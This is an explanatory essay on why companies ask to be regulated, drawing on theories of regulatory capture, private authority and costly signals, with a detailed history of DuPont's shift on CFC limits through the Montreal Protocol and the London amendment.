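# Companies that asked to be regulated: DuPont, BP, Facebook and the AI developers

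## Why a company would ask to be regulated, and what authority it could gain

A call for regulation is a company's public request for binding rules on its own industry. It differs from a voluntary pledge, which a company makes about its own conduct and can drop when it likes. In the 1980s DuPont, then the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer), came to support international limits on them. The oil company BP asked governments to put a price on carbon dioxide emissions. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, asked for new internet rules in 2019. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, urged US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, as Axios reported in *AI leaders*. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has since proposed AI laws.

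Companies usually oppose regulation because compliance costs money and a regulator takes over some decisions that managers would prefer to keep. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations and oppose those that cost more than they were worth. He expected industry to support him, but some industry representatives did not mind the expensive rules, and a few were afraid he would get rid of them, as he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He returned to his university unable to explain this with the economics he knew.

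### What a company can want from a rule

The most generous explanation is that the company is sincerely worried and cannot act alone. If a safety test adds five per cent to a product's price and only one company runs it, customers will switch to its rivals' untested products. The company would most like everyone to test, but it would rather nobody tested than test alone, so only a law can get it the outcome it prefers. The political scientist Jessica Green described a version of this worry in *Private Standards in the Climate Regime* (2010), among companies that expected climate regulation around 2000. They did not know what starting point a future law would use to measure their emissions, and they feared that early voluntary cuts would put them at a disadvantage instead of earning them credit.

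This explanation is also convenient, because it lets a company keep selling the product while it waits for the law. Until there is a bill, a company that believes the argument will behave much like one that merely uses it.

The other explanations start from profit, and most of them go back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. His *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treated the state as a resource that an industry can use, because it has the power to coerce, which no company has. An industry might seek a subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against competing products, or fixed prices. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, which Stigler used to explain why American oil refiners had obtained import quotas instead of direct payments. He reckoned the quotas cost the country $5 billion a year or more. Control over entry keeps newcomers out. For example,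 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed one new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

A rule against an old product can create a market for a new one. Stigler's example was that butter producers would like margarine suppressed. A single company can benefit in the same way if it sells both the old product and its replacement. The usual example is DuPont, which could expect limits on CFCs to create demand for more expensive substitutes.

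A company may also back a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more than itself, a motive economists call raising rivals' costs. The company's profit can rise even though it pays to comply. For example, if a rule adds $1 per unit to a large company's costs and $3 per unit to its small rivals' costs, and the market price then rises by $2, the large company earns $1 more per unit than before. It may also gain customers from rivals that close. Audits, paperwork and legal departments tend to create this kind of gap because their cost grows more slowly than sales, so a large company pays less per unit.

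Stigler's main example of the motive came from railways and trucks. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Comparing the limits across states, Stigler found that they were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer (trucks threatened the railways mainly over short distances). Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' interest clearly influenced the limits, but so did the farmers' interest and public concern about damage to roads.

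A company may also want one rule in place of many. A business that sells across the United States can face a different law in each state, and a national law can override them all, which lawyers call preemption. Axios noted that many technology companies supported a national privacy law in principle, although Congress never passed one. Without the text of the proposed law, it is hard to tell whether such a request would tighten or loosen regulation. A strict national standard could be more demanding than the fifty uneven ones it replaces, but a weak one that cancels strict state laws amounts to deregulation, even if the company describes it as a call for rules. Companies may also value predictability for its own sake. Those that Green studied disliked the deadlock between governments over climate policy because they could not tell what they would have to pay, or when.

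Other calls for regulation are defensive: a company that expects a severe law can try to head it off by offering something milder. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), which is sceptical of new technology laws in general, cites earlier scholarship arguing that social media companies began policing their users' posts partly to keep governments from stepping in. Supporting a mild bill can serve the same purpose as this self-regulation, because legislators who have just passed one law on a subject are often slow to take up another.

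Finally, a call for rules can help a company repair its reputation. Axios observed that technology companies had asked for regulation before 2023, but typically after a product had caused a public outcry. The AI companies asked much earlier in the life of their product, so reputation repair is a weaker explanation for their requests. The other explanations remain possible, and some people in the industry already feared that strict rules would entrench the companies then in the lead.

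### Bootleggers, Baptists and regulatory capture

In practice these motives occur together. Yandle explained why the combination works so well with the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for one day a week. As Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, the bootleggers might not have got such a law on their financial interest alone, so they needed someone with a moral case to argue for it in public. Yandle added that the regulators were also content, because a simple ban is easy to administer.

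The moral arguments that succeed can change with the government. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by someone who later became a regulatory official, tested Yandle's theory against experience in several US administrations. It found the alliance in all of them, but the winning moral arguments differed greatly from one to the next. A company that wants a rule therefore has some reason to describe it in terms the current government finds persuasive.

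In Yandle's story the two groups are separate, but a company that calls for regulation can belong to both at once. Its founders and scientists may fully believe the safety argument while its finance department notices that the rule would hurt smaller rivals. Outsiders usually cannot separate the two motives, and people inside the company may not be able to either.

Stigler held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that costs each consumer a few dollars a year is not worth a consumer's time to study, but it may be worth millions to each of a few producers. The producers therefore organise and give political parties the votes and money they need. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who had shown that small, compact groups find collective action easier. People now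 call the result regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

Stigler's claim is too strong as he stated it. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and Stigler himself granted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt the industries that bear them. He also described limits on what an industry can get. Small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Procedure also causes expensive delays, and powerful outsiders cannot be kept out of the discussion. A large company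 that invites regulation therefore takes a risk, because it does not control what the legislature does in response.

A rule that favours established companies may still benefit the public on balance, for example by preventing serious harm. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, a sympathetic reader of Stigler. American law requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, which large established companies can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their fixed costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

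Self-interest does matter in the details. A company that is right about the need for a law may still be wrong, or less than candid, about where the law's threshold should fall, whom it should exempt and which state laws it should override. A legislature can therefore reasonably accept the company's general argument and distrust its draft. It also has to decide how much authority to give the company's opinion the next time.

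### Authority and influence

A company has authority when others defer to its judgement because they accept its right or competence to judge, without being forced or paid. Influence is broader and covers any effect on decisions, including through lobbying, campaign money and control of a technology that a government needs. A company can therefore have a lot of influence but hardly any authority.

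In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), Hurd gives three reasons why people follow a rule: they fear punishment, they see an advantage in it, or they believe that the rule is legitimate and that they ought to obey. Only the last amounts to authority. Krisch, in *Liquid authority in global governance* (2017), also separates authority from persuasion, and writes of a "surrender of judgment". A senator who studies a company's test results and comes to agree with them has been persuaded. A senator who cannot check the results but adopts the company's proposed threshold anyway, because the company has a record of being right and honest about such things, is deferring to the company.

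Scholars of international relations have studied private authority, in which people defer to someone other than a state. *Private Authority and International Affairs* (Haufler, Porter and Cutler, 1999) examines companies that cooperate across borders to set rules for themselves and others. One chapter covers bond ratings, which Büthe's *Governance through Private Authority?* groups with cases where the people who make the judgements are mostly not the people subject to them. *The emergence of private authority in the international system* (Hall and Biersteker, 2002) extends the idea to religious movements, campaigning organisations and mafias. Its definition of authority is based on uncoerced consent, but that consent can come from apathy as well as trust. This is too loose for judging companies, because a government that adopts a company's proposal when nobody objects has not meaningfully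 accepted the company's judgement.

Green's work offers a practical way to look for authority by seeing who adopts what an organisation proposes. She studied the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules for calculating a company's emissions. Two non-governmental organisations, one of them a business council, published it in 2001 although no government had asked them to. Almost every registry of company emissions later used some version of it. Green calls this entrepreneurial authority, and in *Rethinking Private Authority* she distinguishes it from delegated authority, where states hand a task to a private body. But by her own account, users adopted the Protocol because it saved them effort, prepared them for future laws and improved their reputations. Hurd would call much of that self-interest, so adoption can't be treated as evidence of authority without asking why people adopted.

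A company that calls for regulation differs slightly from these bodies because it asks the state to make the rules. It can gain standing as the party whose view others rely on when they write, apply or argue about those rules. That standing can rest on expertise, which *A Theory of Private Authority* argues is now a main source of legitimacy. A company that makes a dangerous product often understands it better than any official does.

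A company could also gain moral authority, which rests on being seen to act for a principle or for the public, even against its own interests. Companies do seek this kind of authority, although Hall and Biersteker looked for it in religious movements and campaigning organisations and treated companies under the heading of the market. Mende, in *Business authority in global governance*, finds that the various notions of authority combine power and legitimacy with a reference to public interests, and applies all of these to business. Moral authority is probably the more fragile kind for a company. People can trust a drug company's chemists about chemistry while doubting everything it says about prices, but they will find it hard to keep admiring a company's sacrifice once they learn that the company profited from it.

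Authority also depends on third parties. Krisch notes that many people defer to a body because they see others doing so, without having made up their own minds. A company's standing can therefore grow quickly, and presumably fall just as fast. Its authority is lasting if others still defer to it after the commercial circumstances in which it asked for regulation have passed, such as when the market has changed or the company no longer has a product to sell or money to offer.

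### Why an op-ed says little and a bill says more

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, so they have to infer them from its conduct. The standard tool is the costly signal, an act that is believable because an insincere actor would lose too much by doing it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that such signals are needed because a stated intention is not credible when everyone knows the speaker has a reason to bluff.

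The logic fits into one line. Let *c* be the cost of the act, *S* what a sincere company would gain from it and *I* what an insincere company would gain. The act separates the two only if

*I* < *c* < *S*.

An op-ed in favour of sensible regulation costs almost nothing (*c* is close to zero), so both kinds of company will publish one. Suppose a bill would cost the company $200 million a year. An insincere company that wants only the good publicity, worth perhaps $50 million, will praise regulation in general but won't support the bill. A company that values the bill's effects at more than $200 million will support it.

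*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make its statements credible, sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends money it can't recover, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that its own citizens will punish it for breaking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied both ideas to AI, with public commitments to test models as an example of tying hands. A company would sink a cost by closing a profitable product line before any law required it. Endorsing a named bill ties a company's hands to some extent, because journalists, employees and legislators can compare the bill's text with what the company's lobbyists do later. A general appeal for regulation does not tie its hands, because almost any later position is compatible with it.

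Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) models international crises in which a threatened state can respond in many ways, such as arming or changing its alliances. It shows that in such crises, even diplomatic statements that place no direct burden on the speaker can change what others believe. Something similar may hold for companies. When an executive tells a legislature that a product is dangerous, the legislature may respond more strictly than the executive wanted, and customers and investors hear the warning too.

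The signal is also harder to interpret in business than in the textbook case. If an expensive law would cost rivals even more, supporting it may be profitable, so the expense doesn't show that a company is sincere. A company can also safely endorse a bill that everyone expects to fail, or wait until amendments have removed the parts that would have hurt it. Refusing to support a bill is weak evidence of bad faith when the bill is badly written, as many are. The evidence of sincerity is strongest in the rare cases where a company backed a law that had a real chance of passing and would have cost it more than its competitors, and did not later try to weaken it.

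### Five questions for each company

The same five questions apply to DuPont, BP, Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic.

1. **What exactly did the company ask for?** A request that names the instrument, the companies it would cover and the penalty can be checked later. It also matters whether the request included preemption.
2. **What did the company stand to gain or lose?** The answer has to include the effect on rivals and on the company's own newer products, and it should rest on what managers could have known at the time.
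3. **Did the company back a concrete law?** Support before the final amendments counts for more than congratulations after the vote, and the position of the company's trade associations counts too.
4. **Did its conduct hold when this became costly?** Prices, competitors and governments change, and a commitment that was cheap in one year may be expensive five years later.
5. **Who deferred to it afterwards?** Governments, rivals, scientists and campaigners may each have treated the company's judgement differently, and where they did follow it, they may have had reasons that had nothing to do with trust.

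## DuPont and CFCs, 1974–1988: from resistance to a phase-out pledge

DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for twelve years, then asked governments for one in September 1986. Eighteen months later it promised to stop making the chemicals. The credit DuPont deserves for the request depends largely on what it had already lost to regulation and how far its chemists had got with replacements.

### What CFCs were for and how they destroy ozone

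Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, which were too noxious or toxic for the home. In the late 1920s General Motors gave the problem to Thomas Midgley, an engineer and self-taught chemist, who solved it with CFCs, small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. To show the American Chemical Society in 1930 that one of them was neither toxic nor flammable, he breathed in a lungful and blew out a candle with it, as Friedlander (1989) recounts in *Environmental Issues*. DuPont perfected the manufacturing process with General Motors and sold the chemicals as Freon. Over the following decades, customers also used them to propel hairspray, blow the bubbles in insulating foam and clean circuit boards.

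By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy that drew on help from DuPont officials. CFCs were a bulk commodity, and DuPont's size gave it an advantage over smaller producers.

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen makes them dangerous higher up. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs nearly all of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. There the sunlight splits off a chlorine atom, which reacts in two steps:

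Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. In the second, a free oxygen atom combines with the one the chlorine took, which frees the chlorine. Because the chlorine isn't used up, it is a catalyst, and a single atom can repeat the cycle a great many times. Stopping production helps only slowly, because the chemicals already in the air keep drifting upward. The chemist Sherwood Rowland estimated in 1987 that ozone loss would get worse for 20 years even if all releases stopped immediately, the Los Angeles Times reported in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

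### A conditional promise and the loss of the aerosol market

In 1972, before anyone had claimed that its gases did harm, DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss the nearly one billion pounds of fluorocarbons that escaped into the air each year. In *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) trace a joint research fund to that meeting. Nineteen companies joined, and the fund eventually paid for at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories.

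Two years later Rowland and Mario Molina, both at the University of California, Irvine, published the chlorine theory in *Nature*. DuPont had just appointed a new chief executive, Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who thought the chemical industry harmed itself by fighting every environmental bill. Under Shapiro the company helped Congress draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In 1980 it broke with its own trade association to endorse a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. Yet its officials defended CFCs in the usual way, asking Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for more research and warning that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

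They also promised that DuPont would stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". A newspaper advertisement in June 1975 repeated the offer, with "reputable evidence" as the test. Greenpeace (1997), in a hostile position paper, pairs the advertisement with a trade magazine's report from a few weeks later that DuPont's chairman had called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". The promise constrained DuPont only loosely, because the company could decide what counted as credible. But it was public and fairly specific, and a later chairman had to answer for it thirteen years afterwards.

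Customers began to abandon CFCs before the federal government banned them in aerosols. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans. Other companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In March 1978 three federal agencies began a ban on nearly all CFC aerosols, which took full effect in April 1979, according to EBSCO. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands introduced similar restrictions, but most of Europe continued to use CFC aerosols.

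Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost 20 per cent of the global market because of this one-sided ban, while ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept their aerosol customers. The American producers now had too many factories. After inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts on the two main compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12. DuPont's experience with a national rule that spared its foreign rivals helps explain why it later insisted on an international one.

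### Shelved research and a wrong forecast

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits to other uses. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and their customers. The customers were politically valuable because they had premises in every congressional district. Senator John Chafee remembered "a parade of CFC users" who told him what he was about to do to their refrigeration businesses (Linden, 1993, *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*). The pressure for new rules soon faded anyway, because President Reagan's appointees at the EPA disliked regulation and because, in 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from well over 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent.

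DuPont then almost stopped looking for substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says the company spent about $70 million on this research in the second half of the 1970s. Linden gives $15 million for the late 1970s, and in 1987 a DuPont spokeswoman gave the same figure for the company's total spending to date. Neither author breaks the number down, so they may have counted different things.

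The research had produced several compounds that would work, but all cost more to make than CFCs or were too toxic. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" at the prices of the time. This was sound business reasoning, but it made DuPont partly responsible for the lack of replacements it reported to legislators later in the decade.

The Academy's milder forecast held only if CFC production stayed flat, and DuPont assured scientists that it would. Robert Watson, then an atmospheric specialist at NASA, recalled company spokesmen describing the market as mature at meeting after meeting. When the chemist Ralph Cicerone argued in 1984 that it was growing, a DuPont manager told him that his figures were scandalously wrong. Output was in fact rising by roughly 7 per cent a year. In March 1986 the EPA confronted the industry with three independent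 studies predicting growth, and DuPont officials told Linden that they had not known about the growth until then. Linden finds this far-fetched, since the world's largest producer could hardly have missed the demand for refrigeration in poorer countries. Watson later accused the industry of lying.

Watson and others had relied on DuPont's view of the market because the company knew the market better than they did. DuPont damaged that trust on a point that outsiders could eventually check.

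### The request of September 1986

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica had been disappearing every southern spring. No model had predicted this "hole", and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible, but the discovery still changed the politics. Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, argued that it was too risky for society to go on experimenting with the atmosphere, and EPA officials were soon saying that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in CFCs would stop chlorine from building up.

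In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reassessed the science, assuming that CFC production would grow rather than stay flat. They found significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. They recommended keeping output at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

DuPont released the public version on 26 September, signed by Joseph Glas, the director of its Freon division. The company supported a protocol "to limit world-wide CFC emissions" under the Vienna Convention, a 1985 framework treaty that set no limits of its own. It named no figure, date or penalty. DuPont still saw no immediate hazard, but it supported a limit because science could not specify a safe rate of growth. It said the limit had to apply worldwide and any further American rules should be consistent with it. The EPA, it said, should work towards those rules through a committee of producers,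 users and environmental groups. DuPont added that substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years, given the necessary incentives.

Maxwell and Briscoe treat this as the critical moment of the controversy. Once DuPont, the largest producer, had conceded that substitutes were feasible, its opponents could ask for much more than it had offered. The EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. The United States entered the treaty talks asking for a 95 per cent cut by the end of the century.

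The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Commission signed on 16 September 1987, was much weaker. It froze consumption at the 1986 level from 1990 and required cuts of 20 per cent by mid-1994 and 50 per cent in 1999, with long exemptions for developing countries. DuPont backed the treaty, but its support depended on assurances that the terms would not give European producers an advantage. On the day of the agreement, its spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the cutbacks were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". DuPont therefore supported a concrete law before its text was final, which is more than many companies do, but it argued for weaker terms and disputed the main provision.

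That same day a NASA research aircraft flew south from Chile into the ozone hole. Its instruments recorded chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) at about 500 times the normal level just as ozone fell sharply. C&EN (1988), a chemists' weekly, later printed the data.

### Refusal and reversal in March 1988

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Heckert, by then the chairman, replied on 4 March, almost six months after the aircraft measurements. In his letter, which Greenpeace reproduces in part, he wrote that the company stood by its 1975 promise, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

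On 14 March the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0. The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists led by NASA, reported that the northern hemisphere had lost between 1.7 and 3 per cent of its ozone, and up to 6 per cent in winter. The loss was at least twice what scientists had predicted, the Los Angeles Times noted in *Depletion Greater Than Thought*, and it had reached the latitudes where most people live. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed told the head of the Freon division that production had to fall almost to zero, and senior management accepted their advice within a week. On 24 March, twenty days after Heckert had refused the senators, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

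The announcement was a voluntary pledge, not in itself a call for regulation, and at first it set no date for DuPont to stop producing CFCs, saying only that it would do so as substitutes became available. The Los Angeles Times noted the missing date in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* and compared the company unfavourably with foam-packaging makers that had promised to convert by the end of the year. Later in 1988, Glas gave the turn of the century as the date in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. He also urged all nations to ratify the Protocol faster and to begin immediately the review that could tighten it, going well beyond the company's position of the previous September.

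### How far the substitutes had got

When DuPont pledged to phase out CFCs in 1988, it had promising candidates for replacements and a research lead, but no replacement ready for the most important uses, though short accounts often say it changed sides once it had one ready to sell.

The leading candidate was HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine and so does not deplete the ozone layer. DuPont had identified it as a replacement for Freon in 1976, patented a process for making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 further patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal agreement, according to Dialogue Earth. But two days after the pledge, company officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*) that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. HFC-134a still had to pass long safety tests, and Steed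 would offer no guarantees, since a slight change in such a compound can greatly alter its toxicity. DuPont had recently begun a two-year animal test of a promising solvent for the electronics industry, and the biologists advised it to abandon the compound before the test ended. If DuPont had to abandon HFC-134a too, it might have to start again while American, European and Japanese competitors pursued a market worth $2.7 billion a year.

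DuPont invested in CFC substitutes before it knew whether they were safe. Falkner reports that the company revived its research programme in 1986, before the Protocol existed, and committed over $30 million to it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company at the time. It planned to finish a factory by 1992, a year before the toxicity tests would end. It had also organised a consortium of 14 producers from ten countries to share those tests, so its rivals would learn which compounds were safe at the same time as DuPont. Its advantage was presumably more in knowing how to manufacture them.

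In 1988 the industry did not expect commercial quantities of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont announced that it would start production by the end of 1990. The managers who made the phase-out pledge did not know that the timetable would shorten, so they were taking a real, if calculated, risk.

### Why a company decision was not enough

The new chemicals were going to be expensive. Maxwell and Briscoe report projections of 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. An expert team that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated production costs at 3 to 5 times those of CFCs, and DuPont's spokeswoman spoke of 2 to 5 times. A manager at Pennwalt, another American producer, said there would be "no martyrs in this business willing to pay double". The increase hardly mattered to some buyers, because it would add only about $15 to the price of a $700 refrigerator. But CFCs made up 25 to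 40 per cent of the cost of insulating foam.

An example shows how this affected DuPont's choices. Its numbers are invented, except for the price ratio, which is the low end of Maxwell and Briscoe's range. Suppose a company sells 100 million kilograms of CFCs a year at $1 per kilogram, and they cost 95 cents per kilogram to make. The substitute sells for $5 per kilogram and costs $4 to make, and the company must also spend $20 million a year on research and new plant.

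| | Sales (million kg) | Margin per kg | Research and plant | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 100 (CFCs) | $0.05 | none | $5 million |
| The company switches alone | 2 (substitute) | $1.00 | $20 million | –$18 million |
| Every producer must switch | 50 (substitute) | $1.00 | $20 million | $30 million |

If the company switches alone, nearly all its customers go to rivals that still sell CFCs for a dollar. If every producer must switch, customers have no cheaper supplier. Many use less or find another technology, so sales halve, but the company still earns six times what it did before. A rule that covers only one country produces a result between these two, because foreign producers can still sell the cheap product to customers who want it, as DuPont had experienced after 1978.

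The result depends on how many customers remain. With these numbers, the company needs to sell 25 million kilograms of the substitute to match its old profit, so it would be worse off if a rule drove away more than three-quarters of demand.

A limit on production can also make the old product more profitable for a while by creating a shortage. If a cap reduced the company's CFC sales from 100 to 80 million kilograms and the price rose from $1 to $1.30 per kilogram, its profit on them would rise from $5 million to $28 million. In August 1988 the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* that the EPA projected a gain of about $7 billion for the five American producers from the Protocol and the shortages that followed. A Wall Street analyst told the paper that DuPont's CFC profits in 1987 were already 50 per cent above those of 1986, though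 the Protocol can't have been the whole reason, because none of its limits were yet in force. DuPont said it would put most of the money into research on alternatives.

None of this settles whether the company was sincere, because a producer that cared only about the ozone layer would face the same table.

### Why DuPont changed its position

Patent expiry probably did not prompt DuPont's change of mind. General Motors patented the CFC family around 1930, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the original ones had run out nearly four decades earlier. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had not influenced them. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, said in 1990 that the chemical industry had supported the Protocol because patents no longer protected CFCs and the treaty let companies sell new, more profitable compounds. His point about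 profit still holds, since a company earns little on a chemical anyone may copy and more on one it can patent. Andersen and colleagues report that some opponents of the ozone science even claimed the producers had contrived the whole theory to sell HFCs, but the producers fought the theory too hard for that to be true.

DuPont attributed its decision to science. One of its officials, Dwight Bedsole, testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect in the week of the decision. Heckert recalled that the company had not hesitated once hard evidence appeared. Glas told the *New York Times* that his children had called the news fantastic, a story that Abbotts (1990) repeats in *Making of the Ozone Hole*. The timing supports DuPont's account. The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings between 4 and 24 March 1988, and nothing important changed in the price of substitutes or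 the state of the patents during that period. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, also gives science a leading part. It argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both DuPont and the US government, and that the company and the government then changed the situation for everyone else.

Bedsole's testimony is weaker than it sounds, though. DuPont had worked out the commercial side in 1986, so its managers could easily have had no reason to mention money that week in 1988. The 1986 decision also fits poorly with the idea that DuPont was waiting for hard evidence, because in its September statement the company still maintained that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. Its scientists had shown what continued growth would do, but others had been warning about growth for years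 while DuPont denied there was any growth. According to Linden, a DuPont scientist was still arguing in print in 1982 that CFCs were short-lived, though the company's own scientists later agreed that the question had been largely settled in the 1970s.

Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's shift mainly by profit. They argue that CFCs had become a marginal business, that the substitutes promised higher margins and fewer competitors, and that only governments could create a market for them. Glas spoke openly about this opportunity. Greenpeace quotes him as saying that, with $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide and 70 per cent of that about to be "regulated out of existence", there was "a tremendous market potential".

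DuPont had a clear profit motive, but that does not explain the timing. In 1980, margins were already thin and DuPont already had its process for HFC-134a, yet it shelved the research and lobbied against new rules. Profit also does not explain why DuPont moved before the European producers, which Maxwell and Briscoe say had the same long-term economic interests. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Something must have made regulation look more likely, or more dangerous, to DuPont than to Atochem. Besides profit, Maxwell and Briscoe cite the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

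That threat explains DuPont's shift in 1986 better than anything else. By then Steed and Kevin Fay, who directed the Alliance, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had already lost a large market to a rule that its European rivals escaped, and a diluted treaty was better for it than a fast American phase-out. This also explains why it wanted American rules to be consistent with the international agreement, much as a company today might ask for one national law instead of many state laws.

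It explains the March 1988 pledge less well. David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, was threatening to sue the EPA to make it regulate beyond the treaty. But Thomas told reporters just after the panel released its findings that he did not expect further American controls, and the rules his agency issued that August only carried out the Protocol's 50 per cent cut, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. DuPont's managers apparently expected otherwise. Maxwell and Briscoe found that they thought the panel's findings would bring the deadlines forward, and knew that a public pledge would push customers to change over sooner. Most plausibly, the science determined when DuPont made the pledge, and two years of preparation for new rules and new products had made it affordable.

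Malloy, DuPont's vice-president for external affairs, also told his colleagues that other producers would publicly leave the CFC business if DuPont did not. He wanted the company to announce first and get the largest share of public approval. If he was right about the others, DuPont was giving up a business it could not have kept for long. Mike Harris of ICI was unimpressed, saying it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would eventually disappear.

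## DuPont after 1988: how far governments followed its judgement

DuPont's promise to phase out CFCs won official praise almost at once. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called it an "unmistakable signal that alternatives and substitutes can be available in the near future", Maxwell and Briscoe report. In November 1990 the agency gave DuPont a Stratospheric Ozone Protection Award. The company's customers, who had been its political allies for more than a decade, were less pleased. They owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs and now had to worry about future supplies.

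Thomas treated DuPont's pledge to give up CFCs as evidence that substitutes were coming. DuPont knew the most about making these chemicals, so if it was willing to give them up, it presumably expected to have substitutes to sell. He was inferring this from DuPont's actions, which is a little different from deferring to its opinion.

### The London amendment

Falkner argues that the pledge itself changed the treaty talks. The Ozone Trends Panel had reported a loss of ozone but had not told governments how to respond, and DuPont could have insisted, as most CFC users did, that the Montreal Protocol's 50 per cent cut was a reasonable precaution. When the largest producer accepted a complete phase-out instead, other producers found that goal harder to dismiss. Hoechst, the biggest German producer, accepted a phase-out in December 1988. In March 1989 the European Community decided to ban the five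 regulated CFCs by 2000, and a day later President George H. W. Bush said the United States would do the same, "provided that safe substitutes are available". That spring Hoechst moved its own phase-out date forward to 1995.

Governments wrote the phase-out into the treaty in London in June 1990. By then they disagreed mainly about the date. The European Community proposed 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. DuPont doubted that a complete phase-out by 1997 was possible, and governments settled on 2000.

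Two other parts of the London agreement suited DuPont. Developing countries used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, but their consumption was growing quickly, and they wanted money and technology before they would give up the chemicals. The industrialised countries set up a fund for them and promised easier access to technology but rejected compulsory licensing, so DuPont kept control of its new processes.

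The other concession concerned HCFCs, which DuPont meant to sell as replacements. HCFCs contain hydrogen, so they break down more easily in the lower atmosphere and less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer, though some still does. The London text set a non-binding goal of ending HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. Early in 1989, the EPA had assured American industry that the government would try to protect HCFC-22, the most common HCFC.

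### Control of technology and trust in advice

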